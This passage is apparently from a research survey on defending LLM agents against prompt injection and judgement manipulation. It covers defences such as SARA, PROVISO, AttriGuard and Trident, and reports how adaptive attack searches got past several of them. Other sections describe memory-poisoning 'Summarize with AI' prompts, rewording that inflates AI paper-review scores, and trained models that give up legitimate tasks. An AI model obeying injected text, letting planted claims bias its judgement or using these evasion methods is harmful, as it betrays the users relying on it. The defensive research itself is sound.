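A measure of influence can help decide which actions deserve scrutiny, even if it can't settle whether an action is authorised. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system that works this way. It first turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations, objects and recipients. A separate model, called a probe, then reads each tool result without seeing the user's request and records any action urged in the text, including its arguments. For example, the probe records nothing for an email address listed as contact information, but it does record a request to forward a report to that address.

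The record triggers a review of later calls with real effects, but never blocks anything by itself. A call passes the review only if the user's request covers it, the objects it uses came from earlier authorised steps, and each argument has acceptable support. An address that outside text proposed as a recipient does not become acceptable merely because it appears again in a later tool result.

The developers removed parts of SARA one at a time and tested each version with GPT-4o-mini. Without any defence, about 16% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn. Each cell below gives the AgentDojo result, then the AgentDyn result.

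| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.06%, 0.17% | 63%, 55% |
| No record of actions that outside text urged | 3.37%, 3.02% | 62%, 53% |
| No record of earlier authorised steps | 0.00%, 0.12% | 53%, 42% |
| No veto based on arguments | 2.49%, 2.73% | 65%, 57% |

Checking authorisation without the probe's record stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded, and adding the probe's record stopped nearly all the rest with almost no drop in completed tasks. The record of authorised steps helped the agent use looked-up values legitimately, and without it the agent completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks. This is the clearest evidence so far that the two kinds of information complement each other.

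However, the probe records the action a text called for, whether or not the text influenced the agent, so it does not measure what drove a particular call. Under its rules, SARA could also reject the bill payment that MELON stopped, because the instruction to pay that account came only from the bill. When there was no attack, SARA lowered utility from 72% to 67% on AgentDojo and from 65% to 56% on AgentDyn. In the same tests, AttriGuard lowered it further, to 59% and 47%. SARA's developers ran these comparisons themselves, using four fixed styles of attack, and they describe its judgements as fallible.

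### PROVISO: learn the distinction from examples

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the user must have authorised the operation and its target, but the arguments may come from either the user or outside content. The system is a small neural network that learns from past outcomes, without this rule being programmed in. Its inputs are the user's request, the outside content, the proposed action and an alternative, such as a refusal or a different way to complete the task, each labelled by its role. The network scores the two actions by how likely they are to be safe and useful, and chooses the one with the higher score.

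On AgentDojo, agents with PROVISO completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded. But PROVISO chose between two complete runs that were already protected by other defences, which had attack success rates of 0.20% and 0.32% on their own. PROVISO mostly improved utility, by picking the more useful run. It selected a run that was both successful and safe in 2,147 of 2,516 attacked cases, compared with 2,066 when the better of the two defences was used every time. This requires executing every task twice in an environment that the system can reset.

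A payment test addresses the question of authority more directly. The user authorised an invoice, and the records the agent read conflicted with it in a quarter of 4,096 cases. PROVISO completed 88.5% of the payments correctly, with fewer than 0.4% unsafe transfers. When the researchers stopped the network from rereading the text, correct payments fell to 78.5%, and the drop was 13 points larger in the cases with a conflict. Rereading the text after comparing the sources seems to help.

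It is less clear that PROVISO has learned to use provenance. Yan and colleagues removed the role labels in a test on malicious software packages for agents, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 0.49 points out of 100. The uncertainty interval for that drop included zero. They did not report the same test for payments. In the AgentDojo tests, the network received tool results as part of each candidate run, with no separate label marking them as outside content. They trained a new version for every benchmark and did not test attacks designed against PROVISO.

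### Testing whether an agent relied on permitted evidence

An audit can consider both influence and authority without having to decide in real time whether to block a call. In their audit of provenance sensitivity, Liao and colleagues label each piece of context separately for each part of a tool call. For example, an old address in an agent's notes competes with the right recipient but not with the decision to send an email. They then change or remove pieces of context and measure the effect on each part of the call.

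A correct action may not be enough, because a valid instruction can mask an outdated preference that would otherwise determine the answer. In one case, a user authorised two pieces of baggage, but an outdated preference in the context was for four. The model chose two with the full context, four when the researchers removed the user's current instruction, and two again when they also removed the outdated preference. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons.

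Models give some weight to a statement's labeled source. A competing statement reduced a model's support for the right answer by 2.08 units of log-odds when it was labeled as coming from a trusted source, and by 1.10, about half as much, when it was labeled as untrusted. Untrusted statements seldom changed the action, however. Across five open models given an explicit policy about which sources to rely on, the error rate was 6.7% without an added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. Without the policy, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose to 14.9%.

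The audit depends on people agreeing about what each source may decide. Three outside PhD-level annotators checked 300 of the 1,350 decisions. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a piece of context was an unauthorised competitor, but their final labels matched the research team's only 79% of the time. The audit's tasks had a clear goal and one right answer, so agreement would presumably be lower for a vague request to an assistant. Any check that relies on authority would have the same problem.

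### An experiment that could settle the question

Ahad and colleagues varied the source of a value while holding authorisation fixed, but only in a few cases. SARA's developers compared authorisation checks with and without a record of influence, but did not use cases that differed only in the source of a value. A decisive experiment would combine the two designs.

Each task would appear in six versions. The needed value would come from either the user or a tool, and the outside text would contain no instruction, one that agrees with the user, or one that conflicts with the user. Users would state beforehand what they authorise, so nobody has to infer it afterwards. Current agents would carry out every version under four arrangements: no check, an influence check, an authorisation check, and both checks together. The researchers would record which effects occurred, and separate attackers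 would know how each check works.

The experiment would need far more than 14 tasks. With 14, Ahad and colleagues could measure the change in authorised effects under conflict only to within about 25 percentage points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to five points would take about 350 tasks, 25 times as many, if the new tasks varied as much as the old ones.

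The tasks should also differ in how much they depend on outside text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has a useful classification, which includes 42 tasks that an agent can complete without reading the injection, 65 in which the injection presents a harmful action as necessary for the task, and 78 in which the attack replaces a value the agent needs. An evaluation should report results for the last group separately because an authorisation check may have no independent way to recognise the right value. For example, the only way to confirm which software repository provides a certain function may be to consult that repository.

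The comparison between the authorisation check alone and both checks together would matter most. If adding the influence check stopped more attacks without blocking more legitimate calls, as SARA's results suggest, operators would have a reason to use it. If it didn't, they could use influence measures to investigate incidents but not to decide whether to allow a call. Testing the influence check alone would show whether the problem in the 24 cases also occurs in real tasks. To pass, the check would have to block authorised calls no more often when the needed value came from a tool than when it came from the user.

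## Do the checks hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Experiments on influence checks need attackers who know how each check works, because a real attacker can change the text and try again until something works. Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from fixed attacks that were not adjusted to the defence.

Let $s(a)$ be the chance that a text $a$ gets past a defence. A test with a fixed list $L$ reports the average of $s(a)$ over the list. An attacker who can search a larger set $A$, which includes the list, needs only the best text in it:

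$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a \in L} s(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

The success rate of a fixed list of attacks can be zero even when the best possible attack almost always succeeds. For example, a hypothetical defence might stop all 1,000 attacks on a list but always fail against one text that isn't on it. The measured attack success rate would be 0%, but an attacker who found that text would succeed every time.

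A score also depends on how well known the listed attacks are. When He and colleagues ran four fixed attack styles against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the best-known style succeeded in 1.5% of cases and a less familiar one in 33%. They suspect that developers had already trained the model on examples of the best-known style.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, though some researchers instead use the term for an attack whose text is refined by trying it repeatedly on the target, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The most demanding tests let the attacker do both. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to break many published defences that rely on a model's behaviour, as *Trident* notes.

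### AttriGuard against a persistent search

He et al. ran this demanding kind of test on AttriGuard, which reruns each decision with the outside text rewritten. Their simulated attacker knew the user's task and how the defence worked, and after each try could see which calls the defence had blocked. An automated search had 200 tries at each of 61 random AgentDojo cases, and the attack counted as successful on a case if any try worked. They ran the same search against the defences that had done best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, and MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist them.

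| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 0% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | – | – |
| MetaSecAlign | – | – | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 0% | 9.8% |

On Gemini, the fixed attacks succeeded in 0% of cases against each of three defences, but the search succeeded in 6.6%, 29.5% and 82.0%. With 500 tries per case, the search's success rate rose to 90% against MELON but stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard.

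MELON's proof gives little assurance against an attacker who knows about the check. The proof assumes that a hijacked agent's calls match across the two runs on average, but an attacker can search for injections that make the calls differ.

AttriGuard did much better than the rest, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its 6.6% attack success rate comes from four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate against the same search could plausibly be about 3% to 16%. He and colleagues also used a stricter setting than in their main experiments, with all three rewriting operators instead of two. In a separate test, this setting lowered utility by about three percentage points. An adaptive result shows only how often one attacker succeeded, and a better search might succeed more often.

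Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the same goal, to get the agent to visit a certain website. The visit could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task, so it survived the replay. He et al. compare these cases to delegation, since the user's request arguably covered the action. This pattern is fairly reassuring about actions unrelated to the request, such as sending money when the user asked for a summary of emails. It is less reassuring about the payment to Mallory, because there the user did ask for a payment.

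### Trident with and without a careful user

Trident's results depend on how the user answers its approval requests. None of the fixed attacks on ReplanInject succeeded on any of four models when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, up to 4.8% succeeded. On AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks succeeded against the open model gpt-oss-120b even when the user rejected every such request. The attacker's goal was again a visit to a web page, which the standing rules for Slack tasks allowed without approval.

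The developers then attacked Trident adaptively, though only with GPT-4.1. They used an automated search, tuned separately against each defence, and three styles of injection written to exploit Trident's design. When every request was approved, the strongest attack raised the success rate from 4.1% to 10.0%. Every successful attack first produced a request that showed the attacker's action, so a perfectly careful user would have stopped them all.

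Real users fall between these two cases. The developers calculate that a user who wrongly approved one in ten of the revealing requests would have let through at most 0.6% of the fixed attacks. The real error rate may be higher, given how often people in Yan's study approved actions that went beyond the task. The danger is greatest when the user leaves the whole decision to a document, as in "do what this email says". On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, between 14% and 28% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

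### Which guarantees survive a hijacked model

Trident limits how many outcomes an attacker can select. Ordinary software enforces that limit, so it holds even if every model in the system misbehaves, and an attacker can't get past it with better wording. The 10.0% result is consistent with this because those attacks stayed within the limit and the administrator's rules, and the simulated user approved them. Ordinary software also enforces the label checks in CaMeL and FIDES and Progent's comparison between an old policy and a new one, so better wording can't get past those either.

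These guarantees still depend on honest tools, correct decisions about which sources to trust, and software that works as designed. *Trident* formally verifies selected routines of the real program, but the remaining code and the handwritten standing rules could still contain errors.

CausalArmor's bound depends on how a model behaves, because it assumes a margin in favour of the user's action that an adaptive attacker can try to shrink. He et al. state that AttriGuard is "not provably robust". Probes on hidden states and training to resist injection also have no guarantee, so the only evidence for them is how they perform in tests.

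A model that checks hostile text has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because it also receives instructions and data through one channel. In the AttriGuard tests, the search produced text aimed at the rewriting and judging stages as well as at the agent. These attempts failed, which He and colleagues attribute to the short contexts and narrow instructions of the models used in those stages. Such a checker is probably harder to influence than an agent with a long conversation and many tools, but it isn't immune.

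In Progent, the model that proposes changes to the agent's permissions reads tool results, so an attacker who controls those results can influence the changes it proposes. *Trident* tested Progent on ReplanInject with every change approved automatically, and between 7% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Requiring a person to approve each expansion of permissions adds no protection if that person always approves.

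A developer can avoid the problem by not showing the checker any untrusted text, as with Trident's policy model. But the checker then has less information. It can detect that a payment to an unlisted account breaks the rules, but it can't determine whether the user would want the agent to use the account number in an email.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also change the agent's own model through adversarial training. They run attacks on the agent in a simulated environment, collect the ones that work and train the model on them. They want the agent to respond to a poisoned email as it would have without the injection. This is harder than teaching a chatbot to refuse a harmful request, because the agent must ignore the injection and still use the rest of the email to finish the task.

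If training rewards or punishes only the outcome of a whole run, the model can't tell which step went wrong. It can then learn to abandon any task with suspicious-looking data, which lowers both attack success and utility. He and colleagues found such a loss of utility in two earlier trained models, StruQ and SecAlign, both built on a small Llama model. No fixed attack succeeded against either, but they completed only 18% and 24% of legitimate tasks, compared with 35% for the original model.

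MetaSecAlign did not have this problem. It completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 60% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, largely because its training also taught it to write tool calls in the correct format. The adaptive search still found a successful attack against it in about a quarter of cases.

A larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily produce a more resistant agent. He, Wang and colleagues ran two automated tools that find injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these runs produced 7,132 working attacks from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer.

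They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

He, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. A tool that is rewarded for each successful attack tends to reuse an approach that works instead of finding new ones. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing the same idea can satisfy them. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one approach and remain vulnerable to others.

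The evidence for this is only suggestive. Zorz points out that the percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could explain much of it. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They also compared a larger collection with a smaller one, so the result doesn't show that training on many examples is worse than no training.

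The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by approach and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new approach. It then trains the agent token by token, so the model can learn which parts of its reasoning and actions came from the injection. On average, fewer than 0.5% of fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the two small models trained this way. Adaptive attackers, with about 250 tries per task, succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks across three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of legitimate tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

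### Attack rates on deployed models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or more than a year old, and current commercial models are much harder to hijack. In its June 2026 system card, a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the outside company Gray Swan. In other tests of attacks on agents, Mythos 5 did roughly as well as Anthropic's earlier models.

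Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's summary of the system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario.

How reassuring 0.41% is depends on what it counts. If attackers eventually succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios, the model resisted even persistent attackers very well. If the figure is the share of single attempts, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

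$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 56\%$$

Results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 show that an attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reported that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

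If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would have reached 79%. It took about 200, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others. The average success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for the particular task an agent is doing.

After the June models, Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, with its own *System Card* (2026), and version 5.2 in November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The June rates may be too high or too low for either newer version. Low rates on one set of attacks also don't mean that other attacks will fail, and *Trident* cites recent work that found injections capable of breaking frontier models.

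### From an average to a single decision

Suppose an agent has paid Mallory, and its model resists 99.6% of attacks. The operator needs to know the chance that an attack caused this payment. That depends on the resistance rate, how often attacks reach the agent, and how often it would make such a payment without an attack. If there was an attack, it was one of the few that succeeded, so the model's good record doesn't show that this payment was sound.

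Alerts from a check on each tool call are hard to interpret when attacks are rare, even though such a check seems to offer the missing evidence. In an invented example, an agent makes a million tool calls, 100 of which are attacked. A check that catches 95% of the attacked calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others would produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total |
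|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are attacked, $c$ the share of those that the check catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attacked} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

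The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be real. Some checks may have a rate above 1%, judging by how often they intervened on legitimate tasks in the AgentSentry team's tests.

A second check can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the two would agree on about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms. But two models that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows about both can look for text that gets past both.

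The absence of an alert is more informative in this example. It lowers the chance that a call was attacked from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. But that assumes the check catches 95% of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would try to reduce that rate. If it fell to 20%, the check would miss 80 attacks, and a call without an alert would have about a one in 12,000 chance of having been attacked, little better than with no check.

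The operator might not notice the change, because alerts would fall only from 10,094 to 10,019, and false alarms could easily vary by 100 from one batch of a million calls to the next. To find out whether the check still works, the operator would have to plant test attacks or investigate some of the calls that passed.

Applying the check where attacks are more common makes each alert more likely to be real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of the 100 attacks are among 10,000 payments to new recipients. With the same error rates, checking only those payments would produce about 147 alerts, of which 47 or 48 would be real. A person could review 147 payments, but the other 50 attacks would go unchecked.

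## Can a check catch text that biases a judgement without giving an order?

Counting alerts on tool calls works only if an attack leaves something for a check to find, such as an injected order or a payment to the wrong account. Judgement manipulation, which means biasing an agent's assessment with content that contains no instruction, may leave neither. Suppose an agent reviewing a scientific paper reads the author's claim that leading experts admire it, and gives it a higher score than it otherwise would have. Or suppose an agent shopping for headphones reads a seller's claim that audio experts recommend a pair, and buys that pair instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen. Both agents still did what their users asked, and the headphones were among the products the second agent was free to buy.

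### How far wording moves a review

Some authors began by giving AI reviewers direct orders. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with concealed instructions, often in white or microscopic text. Conferences can ban hidden text and search for it. Rewording a paper to sway an AI reviewer is much harder to police, because all authors revise their wording.

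Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its text. A language model rewrote the abstract, an AI reviewer scored the new versions, and the highest-scoring version became the starting point for the next round. The model either kept the meaning exactly, wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerated the contribution.

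On 80 rejected conference papers, the best of these three strategies raised the average rating for more than 60% of papers, and by a statistically significant amount for about 38%. Where the rise was significant, it averaged 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Chance can't explain the 38%, because testing three strategies at the 5% level each could produce a false success for at most 15% of papers. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though the papers' experiments had not changed. Each attack took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

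Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, revised the presentation of whole papers without changing the methods, figures or results. Across three AI reviewers, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Repositioning a paper against earlier work raised scores more than polishing its sentences did. Drawing attention to strengths reliably helped, but trying to explain away weaknesses often backfired.

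*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of rhetoric matter by giving five AI reviewers 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers. The rewrites changed each paper in opposite directions, for example by making its claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Bolder claims raised the overall rating by 0.19 points on average, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Emphasising the comparisons already in the paper raised it by 0.29, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. An AI reviewer may therefore penalise an honest author for writing cautiously. A stricter prompt, which told the reviewer not to reward presentation, lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to rhetoric.

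### How far wording moves a purchase

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents built on 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Over more than 80,000 trials, they varied prices and ratings, and inserted lines such as "This product is a best seller!" The inserted lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points when people did the same task. Ratings, prices, the order of the products and the inserted lines shifted the agents' choices by more than 90 points in some cases.

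How often an agent chooses a product can exaggerate the effect of an added sentence, because any small difference may decide the choice when two products are otherwise equal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) therefore raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the headphones with the added sentence, whether that sentence was a bestseller claim or neutral. But the neutral sentence offset a price only 2% higher, while the bestseller claim offset one 12.9% higher.

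The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" influenced GPT-4o's choices as much as a 19.8% price difference, and Claude Sonnet's as much as a 1.6% difference. Claude still tended to choose the recommended product when prices were equal, but a small price difference was enough to reverse the choice.

Praise can also lead an agent to a product that doesn't work for the task. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between software tools. Praise with no checkable claims raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the praised tool had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano's share of wrong choices rose from 16% to 51%. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

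Companies are already trying to influence AI recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reports that over 60 days its security researchers found 50 different prompts in emailed links, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Weeks later, the user might ask which supplier to choose and get a biased answer.

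Unlike the praise in the experiments, these prompts contain an order, but they are meant to bias a later judgement. They also arrive as the user's own message, so a defence that trusts all user messages would trust them. Microsoft did not measure how far recommendations shifted. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot.

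### What the four views can do

Defences that look for injected orders find little to flag in persuasive text. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) reports that PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions, missed most manipulation that worked through content, and that heavier cleaning damaged the original text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of AI judges, found that their accuracy often rose when a wrong answer carried a note claiming that an evaluator had verified it, apparently because the judges treated the note as a reason for suspicion. But only 11% to 60% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed the emotional tone of the better answer.

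The counterfactual tests of view one mostly look for an unusual tool call, and praise in a paper contains no request for one. AttriGuard excludes such text-only attacks. A purchase does involve a tool call, so Louck and colleagues could test AttriGuard on false claims like the one that made an agent install poolwarden instead of connreef. AttriGuard stopped seven of 131 otherwise successful attacks. Rewriting a false statement as a report of what the text claims still leaves the claim for the agent to use.

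CausalArmor, by contrast, would flag honest choices too. Louck and colleagues point out that a request to choose a product names no product, so the listings influence the choice more than the request does, even when the choice is honest. CausalArmor would then try to remove instructions from the listings, which contain none.

When text biases a judgement without giving an order, a probe trained to detect injected instructions has no instruction to detect. Heavy attention to a product's description is also normal when an agent is choosing a product, so it doesn't by itself indicate manipulation. Written reasoning can help more. In the package tests, agents cited the false claim as their reason, so an investigator would know which claim to verify. Reviews are less revealing. In one example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a new abstract raised a paper's rating from 3 to 6, and the AI reviewer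 also listed more strengths and fewer weaknesses. A reader of that review would see arguments about the science and no sign that the abstract's wording had prompted them.

View three protects the agent's plan but not its judgement. A system like CaMeL could fix the steps in advance, so that the agent reads the paper, gets a score from an isolated model and submits it. The isolated model would still read the praise in the paper. Trident would count the information that gets through, but a score from 1 to 10 carries only about 3.3 bits, and a choice between two products carries one bit. Any limit low enough to block a manipulated answer would also block an honest one.

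Restricting what the agent reads helps when a task needs only a few facts. In Wang's experiment, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the tools' limitations were described in prose alongside praise. When the registry listed the limitations as separate fields without sales text, the figure was 88%. Adding the sales text back beside the fields reduced it to 75%. A shop could present battery life and weight this way, but a reviewer has to read the paper's argument.

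Under view four, neither agent has exceeded its permissions. A spending limit caps the loss but would rarely prevent the manipulation. The bestseller claim offset about $17 in price on a $130 pair of headphones, so a $150 limit would allow the purchase. A journal can limit the damage by having an editor make the decision, although a favourable AI review may still influence the editor.

### Repeating the judgement

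A more suitable test changes only the persuasive wording, repeats the judgement many times with each version, and compares the difference in judgements between versions with random variation. Repetition matters because a language model can give different scores to the same paper. The test estimates whether the agent has Judgment Integrity for that particular change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues had the AI reviewer assess each paper eight times before the change and eight times after it. They illustrate the kind of result this can produce with these ratings:

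| Abstract | Eight ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3.875 |
| Reworded | 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.125 |

The average rose by 1.25 points. If the wording made no difference, any eight of the 16 ratings were equally likely to belong to the reworded abstract. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight ratings from 16. The reworded abstract's ratings add up to 41, the highest total possible, which requires the single 6 and seven of the eight 5s. Only eight of the possible choices do this, so the probability of such a large rise by chance is

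$$\frac{8}{\binom{16}{8}} = \frac{8}{12{,}870} \approx 0.0006$$

A single review of each version would have shown much less. The original abstract received ratings from 3 to 5, so a rise from 4 to 5 could easily be random. Even the full test doesn't prove what caused any one rating. One of the eight original reviews also gave a 5, so an author who received a 5 with the reworded abstract might have received a 5 with the original, though probably not.

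Detecting smaller shifts takes more repetitions. The original ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.64, so if both versions vary this much, the difference between two averages of eight reviews has a standard error of about 0.32. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points on average. That shift would be 1.4 standard errors, which could well be chance. With 32 reviews of each version, it would be 2.8 standard errors. A journal could run 64 reviews to test a system before adopting it or to investigate a suspicious paper, but a shopping agent could hardly repeat every choice that often.

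The comparison also has to allow for the effect of rewriting. Li, Wang and colleagues found that low first scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high ones tended to fall, whichever rhetoric the rewriter used. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually low score is partly bad luck and the next one is likely to be higher. An investigator who rewrote only papers with low scores would therefore find an effect even if wording didn't matter. Comparing two rewrites by the same model, one more persuasive than the other, avoids most of this problem.

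For a choice between products, the tester would compare how often the agent picks each one and alternate their order. Wang's agents chose the first of two identical tool listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second. A tester can also vary the price, as Buecheler and colleagues did, to see whether an influence decides the choice or only breaks ties.

The tester first has to convert the agent's written recommendation into a number. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 means the agent presents the promoted product as a serious option alongside the standard advice. A language model assigns the score, so the tester also needs to check that the model grades consistently.

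### When persuasive wording is evidence

The repeated test shows whether wording changed a judgement, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. This is easiest when two versions contain exactly the same information, because any consistent effect is then a bias. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o chose the first product until it cost 22.3% more than the second. Claude Sonnet did so until it cost 7.6% more, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference.

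A task with a known right answer also avoids the problem. For example, a tool with a 5 MB limit can't handle a 300 MB file, however enthusiastic its description is. But an agent with a reliable way to get the right answer wouldn't need to make a judgement.

Papers are harder. Yang and colleagues treat experimental data, figures, equations and proofs as fixed evidence, and allow changes to the framing and, within limits, the explanation. This rule is easy to apply, but some of the changes it permits may still matter to a fair judgement. A better account of earlier work, for example, may help a reviewer see what is new in a paper, so part of the 1.21-point gain could be legitimate. Rewriting can also add false content. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI rewrites of 60 conference papers raised scores more often than they lowered them, but also added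 interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

Li, Zhang and colleagues define irrelevance through human judgement. If $V(x)$ is the score that expert reviewers would agree on for paper $x$, then a changed version $x'$ has the same merit if

$$|V(x') - V(x)| \leq \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for ordinary disagreement among reviewers. The definition is sensible, but checking it for a particular paper requires the experts whose work the AI reviewer was supposed to save. In their experiment, they relied on leaving everything except the abstract unchanged. That is more convincing for the versions that kept the meaning than for those that exaggerated the contribution.

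If audio experts really do recommend a pair of headphones, their endorsement is evidence that gives a buyer a reason to pay more. GPT-4o seems to have treated the claim partly as evidence, because the same sentence about audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. Buecheler and colleagues assume that the claims they use are true, and do not call the agent's response irrational.

A false expert endorsement of a product can use exactly the same words as a true one. Removing the endorsement and having the agent choose again would produce the same shift in either case. A test that changes only the text therefore can't separate evidence from manipulation here, however many times the agent repeats the judgement. The check needs information from outside the text about whether an expert recommended the product.

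### Who may say what about whom

In *Standing, Not Truth* (October 2026), Louck and colleagues propose using the speaker's identity. A package registry knows who published each description, but an agent normally reads the description as a plain statement of fact. Their check turns each claim into four parts: the speaker $s$, the subject $u$, what the claim is about $p$ (such as whether a package is still maintained), and the value $v$ it asserts. A claim is admissible if

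$$s = u \quad \text{or} \quad s \in \mathrm{AUTHORITY}(p)$$

where $\mathrm{AUTHORITY}(p)$ is the list of parties the platform allows to make claims of that kind about others. The value $v$ plays no part in the rule. The claim that connreef is discontinued fails because poolwarden's publisher neither publishes connreef nor appears on the list for that kind of claim. The system removes the offending sentence, and the agent then chooses again.

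The researchers built 72 cases in which one package's description makes a false claim about a competitor. The claims changed 131 of the 144 choices made by two models. The table compares ways of stopping those 131 attacks. It also shows how many of 348 choices between real packages, with no planted claim, each method disturbed.

| Method | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Ordinary choices disturbed, of 348 |
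|---|---|---|
| Standing check, removing the flagged sentence | 130 | 0 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| Deleting every description | 131 | 40 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348, all refused |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours the standing check because the researchers designed the attacks around the kind of claim it detects. They also wrote the CaMeL policies, since CaMeL comes with none for a package registry. Still, the check flagged only six of 645 pairs of real packages and products. On 13 other models, the false claims succeeded in 50.7% of choices, and removing the sentence containing the claim left 10.3% of those successes in place. Some of these remaining successes had nothing to do with the claim, because 6.6% persisted even after the researchers deleted the whole description.

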